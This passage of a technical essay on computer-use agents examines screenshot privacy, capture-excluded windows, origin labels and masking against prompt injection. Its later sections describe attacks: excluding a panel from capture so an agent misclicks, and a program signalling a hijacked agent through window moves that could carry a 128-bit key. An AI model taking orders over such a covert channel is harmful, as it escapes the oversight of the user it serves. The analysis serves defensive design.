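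Labels on a screenshot would not affect the timing of the graphics processor. The compositor's record of windows might be more useful, because it could show that an unfamiliar app had put translucent windows over Google Authenticator. This is an inference. Harmless apps also use translucent windows, so a warning based on that record alone could raise many false alarms.

### What a capture permission covers

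An agent with permission to record the screen doesn't need a side channel. If the user shares the whole display instead of a single window, the permission covers the mail program as well as the shop. In Anthropic's documented loop, each screenshot shows the full display, so the stranger's email and the chat banner would appear in every screenshot until they left the screen.

Kaspersky reports that Android automatically hides one-time passwords and other secret data when it detects a screen recording. An agent that relies on screen recording probably couldn't complete a login that needs such a code, so the user would have to type it, which would be reasonable for many people.

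Program labels could help limit what the agent sees. If software knew which program owned each window, it could remove the mail window before the screenshot left the computer, and Apple's capture framework already lets a program leave out chosen applications. But the delivery address would stay, because it is in the same browser window as the Buy button. A web-origin label wouldn't separate them either, since both come from the shop. The software would need a separate rule about which content is private.

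Masking against prompt injection doesn't solve this problem. It may keep a stranger's email from the privileged model, but the quarantined model reads the email if the task requires it. If the same company runs both models, it still receives the text.

### Windows missing from the picture

An application can also exclude its own windows from capture. IOActive (2026) describes how this works on Windows, where applications such as Signal use it. Since the May 2020 update to Windows 10, an excluded window is missing from the capture. Older versions show a black rectangle in its place. The compositor enforces the exclusion, so it applies to ordinary capture programs. macOS has a similar setting.

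The black rectangle is more useful to an agent than a missing window because it shows that something is there. If Signal's window is missing from the screenshot, the agent may try to click a Buy button behind it and click on Signal instead. The same can happen when an agent's own software leaves an overlay out of the capture.

An attacker could cause the same mistake deliberately by excluding the utility's panel from capture. Comparing two screenshots, as Xu's defence does, would probably not reveal the panel, because it would be missing from both. Looking up the window under the pointer should still find it. No study described here tested this attack.

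Privacy and integrity conflict here. A record of a hidden window's owner and position would let software stop the click, but it would also reveal that Signal was open. Software could instead block the click and tell the model only that it could not click there.

### What the labels reveal

Operating systems already treat some of this information as private. macOS limits access to window titles, and since Android 11, an app can't request a full list of the other apps on the phone. However, the Pixnapping researchers found a way to check whether a particular app is installed, and Google marked the problem "won't fix", according to The Hacker News' *Pixnapping Android Flaw* (2025). Android also doesn't tell an app which screen of another app is in front, but Chen and colleagues managed to infer it.

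Solaris took a stricter approach. Oracle's *Trusted Extensions Developer's Guide* (2014) explains that the window server creates separate windows, window data and clipboard selections at each sensitivity level. This should make it harder for a PUBLIC program to discover what is open at a higher level.

A full set of origin labels would gather much of this information in one place. A program label could reveal that the user has a dating app open, a web-origin label could name a clinic, and an author label could name the person who sent an email. Labels that identify a source more precisely are more useful against injection but also reveal more. Seip and colleagues' division of content into operator-controlled and user-generated reveals very little, but it can't distinguish a trusted friend from a stranger.

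Even a masked region can leak information, since the tags on Secure-CUA's boxes give the approximate length of the hidden text. Chen and colleagues found that the length of a network request was enough to distinguish 10 of the 11 questions on one screen of a tax app. Similarly, the length of a masked answer might reveal it if there were only a few possible answers. Nobody appears to have tested this with an agent's masks.

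The labels could also become a covert channel, much like the redraw notices that EROS removed. If an agent's software reported every window's position, a program could signal a hijacked agent by moving its own window. This would add little risk if the agent could see the whole screen, because the program could display its message there. It would matter if the software hid the program's window from the screenshot but still reported its position. On a 1920-by-1080-pixel screen, a window's position can encode about 21 bits, so a program could send a 128-bit key in seven moves.
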